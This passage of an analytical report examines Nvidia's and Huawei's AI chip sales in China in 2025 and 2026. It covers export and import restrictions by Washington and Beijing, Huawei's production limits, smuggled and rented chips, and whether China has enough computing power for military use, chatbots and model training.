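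Rated speed also somewhat overstates Huawei's performance. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a 910C has between a third and a half of the performance of an H200, well below the 76 percent that TPP implies. By his estimate, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal 190,000 to 286,000 H200s. If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were all H20s, they would equal about 101,000 H200s, so Huawei would still lead, but by a factor of two or three instead of four. Huawei surely also shipped some older, weaker Ascends, which would reduce its total further.

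Memory bandwidth is often the better measure for running models, and Nvidia leads on it whether its chips were H20s or H200s. The H20 has a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second and the H200 has 4.8, while the Institute for Progress's comparison implies about 3.2 for Huawei's 910C. At those rates, Nvidia's chips would have had 48 percent more total bandwidth than Huawei's if they were all H20s, and 78 percent more if they were all H200s. If every Nvidia chip was an H20, a Chinese company running a chatbot could therefore regard Nvidia as the larger supplier, while one training a model could regard Huawei as the larger.

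Both cases leave out Blackwell chips, which are several times as powerful as the H200. A modest number of them among the 678,000 would put Nvidia ahead in computing power even if the rest were weak. The title of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, suggests that the shipments included some stronger chips, because nobody would choose H20s or workstation cards to train a leading model. But Chinese developers could equally be training on Nvidia chips that they bought in earlier years or rent abroad, and a count of new shipments to China would include neither.

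## Whether Washington or Beijing shut Nvidia out

US rules alone can't explain why Nvidia sold almost no H20s in China in the second half of 2025. Washington began licensing the chip again that August, but by then Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy it.

Beijing has published almost none of its measures against Nvidia. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg or the Financial Times, and their accounts often leave it unclear whether officials had banned a chip or only discouraged it.

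### Beijing's measures in 2025

Beijing began discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 before Washington restricted the chip. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging Chinese companies to choose domestic chips instead. China also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 doesn't meet, according to a later Bloomberg article reprinted by the investment site Advisor Perspectives (2025).

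The only measure Beijing announced openly in the summer of 2025 came on 31 July, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives the regulator's reasons. Some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and American experts had supposedly disclosed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The article mentions no test of an H20. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips have no "backdoors" for remote access or control.

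The American interest in tracking was real. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks on advanced chips, and Trump officials were looking at tracking as a way to catch smugglers. So an American plan to enforce the export controls gave Beijing a public reason to distrust a chip that the controls allowed.

Over the same few weeks, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Some notices asked companies why they bought the H20 instead of a local chip, whether they had to, and whether they had found security problems in it. Bloomberg's sources said this was not an outright ban. Nvidia replied that the H20 was not meant for government infrastructure, and the Chinese ministries did not comment. Reuters later wrote that Beijing had "de facto blocked" H20 sales from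 around August (*China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, The Standard, Hong Kong). Both descriptions could be right, since a company that has to justify every purchase to a regulator may well stop buying.

In mid-September, Washington was still partly holding up Nvidia's sales to China. It had licensed the H20 on condition that Nvidia hand over 15 percent of the revenue, but it had no rules for collecting the money and Nvidia had not shipped any H20s, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US, China's larger agendas*.

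The RTX Pro 6000D is a clearer case. Nvidia designed this workstation chip, which can also run AI models, to stay within the US limits. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing it and cancel their orders. The Financial Times attributed this to three people. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) relied on its own sources, who said the decision wasn't public. The Financial Times first wrote that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word, according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Asked about the order, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman did not confirm it. He said China opposed discriminatory practices in trade and technology and was willing to talk, according to Chinascope's summary of a Singaporean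 newspaper report.

No US rule blocked these sales, so Beijing alone stopped them. The sales may not have been worth much, though. Companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips, but Reuters found that demand was lukewarm and that some big firms thought the chip poor value. Huang, who was in London when the news broke, said he was "disappointed with what I see" and spoke of the larger agendas the two countries had to work out. By then he plainly knew that US rules weren't his only obstacle.

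In October Chinese customs officers began strict checks on chip shipments at major ports, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. They looked first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, and then for any advanced chip that breached US export controls. Customs had previously done little to stop chip imports as long as someone paid the duty. If the report is right, Chinese officers were now helping to enforce American law. Reuters could not verify the report, and Chinese customs did not comment, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports*.

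PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia* mentions an August instruction for data centre operators to buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers. In November, two people told Reuters about the last measure of the year, which required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) notes that most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the rule could reach very far. But the sources didn't know whether it applied nationwide, and the regulators said nothing. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the rule as in force based on such reports.

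### The H200 from permission to delivery

The H200 is the best test of who was keeping Nvidia out, because Chinese companies badly wanted it and Washington had agreed to sell it. By the end of December 2025 they had ordered more than two million, at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Those orders came to $54 billion, slightly more than Huang's estimate for the entire Chinese market. (Some of that was probably padding, since buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.)

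In mid-January 2026, the same week that Washington formalized its approval in a rule, Chinese customs told import agents that the H200 was not permitted. Officials also called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy it unless necessary. "It is basically a ban for now," one person told Reuters, but said this might change. The officials gave no reasons. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) gives university research as an example of a purchase they might allow.

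Beijing's position changed within two weeks. During a visit by Huang in late January, China approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). However, officials were still working out the conditions, and one source said these were so restrictive that the companies weren't turning approvals into orders (The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*). Nvidia's first US licences arrived in February and covered only small amounts, so Beijing was not solely responsible for the lack of sales in the months that followed.

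Just before the Beijing summit in May, Washington cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each, The Next Web reported, or 750,000 if all ten bought their full allowance. The list included Lenovo and Foxconn as well as internet companies, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. None of them had received a chip by the summit. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the purchases "a sovereign decision for China", according to World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Trump first said that the issue "didn't come up", according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, although other reports quote him as saying that it did.

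Beijing began to relent in July. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to the technology publication The Information. Officials wanted the companies to put Chinese chips first for running models. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. By then the US limit had reportedly risen to 100,000 per company. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest of their chips off the mainland but allowed them to ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)). This permission was of little use because Hong Kong can't supply enough power to run so many chips,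 according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, had to approve every purchase that entered the mainland.

Deliveries were still small at the start of November. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s and that small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, those chips were worth about $16 billion.

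Nvidia's accounts suggest it sold more chips than these deliveries include. Its $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales for the quarter to 25 October would pay for about 89,000 H200s. If "several" companies means four or five, the reported deliveries add up to 40,000 or 50,000. The rest might be among the chips in Hong Kong or have gone to buyers nobody has named. Or Nvidia may have sold fewer than 89,000 and earned more per chip by selling other equipment with them.

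Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips, so weak demand doesn't explain the stockpile in Hong Kong. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, at a list price of over $35 billion. The number ordered is more than 60 percent of the accelerators that IDC expected all suppliers to ship in China in 2026. The companies may not receive these cards, since H200 orders didn't guarantee delivery and Beijing stopped a similar card in 2025. But if officials let the cards in, it will be hard to say that Nvidia is shut out of China.

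### Which government stopped which sales

Both governments were usually restricting something, but not always the same chip.

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Who stopped the sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 to April 2025 | Barred the strongest chips and allowed weaker ones | Urged companies from 2024 to prefer Chinese chips | Washington |
| April to early August 2025 | Barred the H20 | Summoned Nvidia at the end of July | Washington |
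| August to December 2025 | Licensed some H20s and allowed the RTX Pro 6000D | Discouraged the H20 and ordered companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D | Both at first for the H20, then mainly Beijing; Beijing for the RTX Pro 6000D |
| December 2025 to mid-May 2026 | Agreed to H200 sales but licensed few | Blocked the H200, then approved some with conditions | Both |
| Mid-May to October 2026 | Cleared about ten buyers of the H200 | Let in roughly 10,000 per company | Beijing |
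| Blackwell chips, throughout | Barred them | Never had to decide | Washington |

If H20 sales had continued at their early 2025 rate of $4.6 billion a quarter, the four months of the US ban would have cost Nvidia roughly $6 billion in sales, and the next four months, when both governments obstructed sales, about the same again. Beijing also held up $16 billion of H200s in Hong Kong. Beijing therefore probably stopped the larger share of sales, by value, of chips that Washington was willing to license.

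However, the last row of the table could easily outweigh the others. Sellers on the mainland were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of one with H200s, so Chinese demand for Blackwell chips is evidently strong. Only Washington has formally refused to let Nvidia sell them in China, and nobody knows how many Beijing would have allowed in.

Huang's statement to CNA that export controls banned Nvidia and left a vacuum is therefore accurate for the first two periods and for Blackwell. It is misleading about the H200 in May 2026, when the US licences were in place but the chips weren't being shipped.

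### Would Beijing have turned Nvidia away without the bans?

Huang could still be right if the American bans caused the Chinese ones, with Beijing refusing Nvidia's chips only because Washington had shown that it might cut them off.

The timing gives this some support. Nvidia says it had 95 percent of the Chinese market in 2022, so whatever Beijing wanted, it was letting an American company supply nearly everything when the controls began. Customs officers let chips through for three years after that. The harsher measures came only after April 2025, when Washington cut off the H20, which Nvidia had built to comply with US rules. The internet regulator's stated worry about remote shutdown is another form of worry about American power over supply.

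But the September 2024 guidance came before the H20 ban, when Chinese companies could buy the chip freely. It also came two years after the first US controls, so it doesn't show what Beijing would have done without any. Beijing has also kept Tesla cars and iPhones out of some sensitive institutions, although Washington wasn't withholding either. Those limits were narrow, and both companies kept selling to ordinary Chinese customers. The limits make it plausible that Beijing would have barred Nvidia from government work even without US controls, but not that it would have held back hundreds of thousands of chips from ByteDance and Alibaba.

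The customs checks are stronger evidence that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that merely resented American restrictions would have had little reason to stop smugglers from getting around them, but each smuggled Nvidia chip can take an order from a Chinese chipmaker. Beijing also tightened its own rules soon after Washington loosened its restrictions, in August 2025 and again in January 2026. Distrust of Washington might explain this too, but protecting Huawei's sales is a simpler explanation.

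Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in August 2025 that Beijing seemed to be using uncertainty about its rules to create a captive market big enough to absorb Huawei's output, while letting companies buy enough H20s to meet their actual needs. If so, Beijing should admit foreign chips mainly for work that Chinese chips do badly, and the terms of July 2026 fit that pattern well. They allowed the H200 for training and steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference. If Heim is right, approvals should also shrink as Huawei makes more and better chips, and outsiders will be able to check whether they do.

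There is little evidence for some analysts' view that China was instead blocking the chips to get better terms in trade talks. Beijing publicly indicated that the return of the H20 was not part of any bilateral deal, and Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the May summit. If China was bargaining, it hasn't made clear what it wanted in return.

The bans probably led Beijing to refuse Nvidia's chips earlier and more broadly than it would have otherwise. They gave officials a good argument to use on companies that preferred Nvidia. But Beijing's selective approvals look like industrial policy, and even without the bans, officials would have had a motive for them as soon as Huawei had a decent chip to sell. How much the bans sped up Huawei's development of such a chip is a separate question.

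### Views in China

Chinese officials have seldom said publicly that their measures are meant to help Huawei. They talk about security and American discrimination. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons of Nvidia as normal international practice. He spoke conditionally about backdoors, saying what would follow "if" Nvidia's chips had them.

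Reuters reported in September 2025 that Chinese technology companies wanted more of Nvidia's chips even while regulators discouraged them from buying. Engineering staff at these companies also said that Nvidia's chips performed better than Chinese ones. But He Hui, who directs semiconductor research at the advisory firm Omdia, told the Associated Press of a different official mood, saying that "China now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities." Both views could easily be sincere, since officials may be planning for the next decade while engineers have models to train this month.

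None of this made Huang unpopular in China. Onlookers mobbed him when he went out for noodles in Beijing during the May summit. After he resigned in November, the state newspaper Global Times ran a respectful assessment in which Chinese academics called his departure a serious loss for Nvidia. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, global chip sector may enter a new period* (Chen and Yin, 2026) quotes Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, as saying that Huang's greatest contribution was the computing ecosystem he built around CUDA. Liu expected this ecosystem to remain a barrier to competitors after Huang's departure, but he also saw new openings for other countries' chip industries.

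Trump has claimed that Xi praised Huang as an outstanding chief executive when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Isabel Hilton (2026), in the British magazine Prospect, is cautious about this claim because Trump's accounts of the meeting varied. She finds Chinese policy on advanced chips as contradictory as American policy. She also reports that the scandal around Huang alarmed people in China, who feared losing access to Nvidia's tools. A reported 1.5 million developers there use them.

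## Whether China has all the AI chips it needs

In May 2026 Jensen Huang told Fox Business that China had "all the chips they need". Whether that is true depends on what the chips are for. An army may need only tens of thousands. A country whose people use AI every day needs many more, and a company that wants to train a model as good as the best American ones needs a huge number working together. Huang's claim fits military needs best, but those cover only part of his answer.

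### What limits Huawei's output

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has no EUV lithography machines, so it prints circuits with older machines that use light of a longer wavelength. It has to expose a layer several times to draw fine lines, which is slow and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing power. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep fitting about twice as many transistors in the same area as SMIC through 2030.

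Some dies on every wafer have defects, and a large die is more likely to have one than a small die. If defects fall at random, then:

Share of dies that work = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a phone chip that measures 137 square millimetres and works 70 percent of the time, which makes D about 0.26. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and at that defect rate only 18 percent of them would work. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres, which raises the share to 35 percent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about three times as many good ones. (The 70 percent is only an illustration, but smaller dies do better at any defect rate.)

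The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip production much more than the supply of dies does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity, though it won't, because it has other chips to make. According to Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, in 2025 SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough HBM.

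Washington restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight such stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

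A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's sales in the record year Huang praised therefore depended heavily on foreign parts that the company could no longer freely buy.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 varied by a factor of four.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | – |
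| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC (chips shipped in China) | 812,000 | 572,000 by the end of June |

The low figures all came out during 2025 and seem to have been badly wrong. McGuire included 800,000, double the highest public estimate, as an aggressive assumption, and IDC later counted slightly more. Huang had complained that Washington underestimated China's ability to make AI chips, and this evidence gives his complaint some support.

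McGuire's conclusion still holds after the correction. Even in his high case, Huawei produces only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Epoch gets nearly the same result using H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's rated 8-bit speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100. It expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to make 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range.

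Feith gave the Senate a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chips. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so this comes to 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. IDC's count makes that estimate look too low. If each of the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped by June was worth only half an H100, Huawei had already reached 286,000 H100-equivalents with six months to go.

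Epoch's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips is more worrying for Huawei than the total, because only 240,000 use HBM made in China. About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM, 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year.

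Huawei's Chinese rivals add to the supply. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent, with Huawei taking more than half the market. But these rivals also want CXMT's memory, and Epoch expects Huawei's share of that memory to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

Nvidia sells to the whole world, so comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's shows how far behind Huawei is, but not whether China has enough chips. That also depends on what Chinese companies want to do with them.

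### An Ascend chip and an Nvidia chip

| Chip | Computing power (in H100s) | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 0.76 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 0.5 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 0.5 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8.0 TB/s |

Huawei's newer chip is slower than its older one. McGuire took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier dies. The yield arithmetic supports a similar explanation, that Huawei had to shrink the dies to get enough good ones from SMIC.

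Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's 950 with 8-bit numbers and nearly seven times as fast with 4-bit ones. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Nvidia's software uses more of its chips' capacity. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C delivered 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, compared with the 76 percent implied by the chips' specifications.

Some accounts rate Huawei's chips more highly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, and also rates it at 2.8 times Nvidia's H20. These claims contradict each other. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, so no chip can fall between them on that measure, and 2.8 times the H20's speed is only 0.42 times the H100's.

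Huawei does much better on memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip can generate text. The 950DT has more bandwidth than the H100 and half as much as the B300. Epoch guesses that the 950DT will cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300, so a buyer would get the same bandwidth per dollar from either. But the 950DT is the version that needs HBM, and Epoch expects only 320,000 of these chips in 2026. The more plentiful 950PR suits the stage before text generation, when the model processes the user's text, because that stage takes more arithmetic per byte fetched from memory.

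Huawei may improve faster than its critics predicted. McGuire expected no Huawei chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. But in September 2026, Huawei said its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be out in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Somala and Bye mention the faster schedule in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) but still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

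### Full systems and their electricity use

Huang responds to this kind of comparison by saying that Chinese companies can use more chips. Huawei does so in the CloudMatrix 384, which fills 16 racks. Nvidia's nearest equivalent puts 72 chips in one rack.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia rack of 72 B300s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power (in H100s) | 292 | 180 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
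| Link speed per chip | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Electricity (rough estimate) | 610 kW | 150 kW |

The electricity figures come from two data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the largest American site at 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Huawei's chips therefore use about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing power.

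China has enough electricity to run Huawei's chips. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe China's huge build-out of power generation as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. At 2.1 kilowatts each, all 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of Chinese data centres of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States.

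Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, argues that Western analysts pay too much attention to single chips and too little to systems like the CloudMatrix. That is a fair criticism of claims that Ascend chips are useless. But the CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack to deliver 1.6 times the computing power. Big systems make up for weak chips by using more of them, so they don't help a company that can't get enough chips. Cheap electricity can't make up for a shortage of memory either.

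Huawei's next system is supposed to join 8,192 chips, too many for all of them to exchange data at full speed at once, so software will have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. That may work well for models that Huawei can split into many small parts, but Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well it works.

### Huawei's chip-stacking plan

In May 2026 Huawei announced two-layer chips, which offer a way around SMIC's limits. The technique, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, stacks one layer on the other so that up to twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Huawei wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, although the transistors themselves will be no smaller than SMIC's.

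Huawei reports that stacking raised its new phone processor's density by 54 percent, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, and cut its power use by 41 percent. An AI chip is much harder to stack because it gives off hundreds of watts, rather than about ten, and because its larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of all stacked pairs of phone dies would work, compared with between 1 and 2 percent of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies, before counting any bonding failures.

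Huawei has good reasons to try stacking anyway. China has a strong chip-packaging industry, and US export controls don't cover much of the bonding equipment. But the first stacked Ascend isn't due until 2030, and Epoch expects Nvidia to stack denser dies in 2028. Stacking therefore didn't affect whether China had enough AI chips when Huang spoke, and it won't for several years.

### The data centre at Horinger

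Production figures depend on guesses about factories that outsiders can't visit. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026) for Epoch, instead uses satellite images of the Inner Mongolia site. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof indicates how much power the chips inside can use.

The researchers counted and measured the cooling units. They excluded one zone with too few units to cool AI servers, which left four buildings that could support 286 megawatts of equipment. They judged that three of the buildings were running from signs such as coloured smears over the fans in some images, which indicated that the blades were turning. They then estimated which chips Huawei would have had available about four months before each building opened. This gave them an estimate of about 105,000 910Cs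 and 8,000 older Ascends, or 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch's estimate for Horinger is 7 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2. Some of the uncertainty arises because the images don't show which chips are inside.

After a broad search, Epoch found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is good evidence that no Chinese company has an American-sized cluster of chips inside China, but weaker evidence about China's total, since companies can spread their chips over many sites and rent more abroad.

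### Restricted Nvidia chips in China

China also has many Nvidia chips that the US government never allowed it to buy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of these chips had reached China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

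SemiAnalysis has a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says the firm's data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At Colossus 2's rate of 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or twice what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The total would be lower if many of the chips are older, since older chips need more electricity for the same work.

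The public evidence is in trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China, mainly because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which SemiAnalysis considers far too high for ordinary servers. It estimates this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

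These data have several weaknesses, some of which SemiAnalysis acknowledges. Import and export records never match exactly, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The 75-fold ratio is so large partly because Taiwan's direct exports are so small. Licensed H200s probably add to the mismatch, since they travel from Taiwan through the United States. The average price is much better evidence, though it rose in a year when memory prices also rose.

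The $11 billion also accounts for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, it would buy about 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents if they were all B300s. Adding Epoch's middle estimate for the years to 2025 gives 1.2 million, about two-thirds of the 1.8 million. Readers have to trust SemiAnalysis's private sources for the rest, and the firm sells this data to subscribers.

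Diverted chips could also explain part of IDC's puzzling count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the first half of 2026. But at 220,000 a year, they would account for only about a sixth of that count, unless the trade records miss most diverted chips.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries until Washington moved to restrict the practice in November 2026. Many of the chips are in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign cloud services. Before the new rule, it expected that number to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

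Nobody knows exactly how much US compute China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, could narrow the amount only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper end is a limit on what is possible rather than a likely value, because it covers much of what American cloud companies own beyond the chips that American AI developers rent. In August 2026, the US government was still mapping these rentals, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

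Estimates of China's total computing power vary less, but still considerably. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and rented chips to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated 2.8 million from how much AI Chinese people and companies use. Its author acknowledged a lot of guesswork and had already seen the first result, so the close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it from American-designed chips.

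Huang claims that Chinese companies filled the vacuum Nvidia left, and Chinese chipmakers did have more than half of new shipments in early 2026, counted in units. But if the institute's 65 percent figure is right, China will still get most of its computing power from American designs in 2027, more than a year after Huang said Nvidia had conceded the market.

### Military needs

Huang is probably right that China has all the AI chips it needs for military use. If the Chinese army wanted 50,000 good AI chips, that would be about 3 percent of Huawei's output for 2026, and Beijing could give the army priority. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, but he didn't say they were short of chips.

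There are two reasons to doubt that China's army has all the AI chips it needs. Universities with army ties reportedly bought Super Micro equipment, which suggests that some military researchers still prefer foreign equipment. And if the army wants the best models in the world, someone in China has to be able to train them, so the army needs the same chips DeepSeek does.

### Everyday use

ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users. If each of them received 5,000 tokens of text a day, Doubao would have to produce about 20 million tokens a second. In a test that Epoch cites, Nvidia's Blackwell chips each produced 1,920 tokens a second with ordinary software, so Doubao would need about 10,400 of them, or 26,000 H100-equivalents. Tripling that for busy hours gives 78,000, slightly fewer than Horinger has. Huawei can easily supply enough chips for inference on this scale, and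 Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run some popular models.

AI agents change the arithmetic. An agent that writes software or does research can easily produce a million tokens a day. If one in ten Doubao users had one, the total would be 20 times as high, and ByteDance would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice Huawei's expected output for 2026, for one company's customers. (Bigger models would need more chips and better software fewer, so only the rough scale matters here.)

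China could therefore have enough chips for the chatbots of 2025 but far too few for the agents of 2026. Huang's statement was closer to the truth for chatbots, and whether it holds depends on demand, which keeps growing.

### Training the best models

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips for training. DeepSeek named computing power as its main constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States because of the gap in computing power, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Developers have an interest in claiming a shortage, which excuses weak results and may persuade Beijing to approve more imports. But they told Lex Fridman the same thing, and Huang agreed with Fridman.

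A lack of money is part of the problem. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire instead thinks Chinese companies spend little because they can't buy the chips. The big internet companies' $35 billion order for Nvidia graphics cards in the autumn of 2026 supports McGuire's view. Chan's point probably applies better to start-ups.

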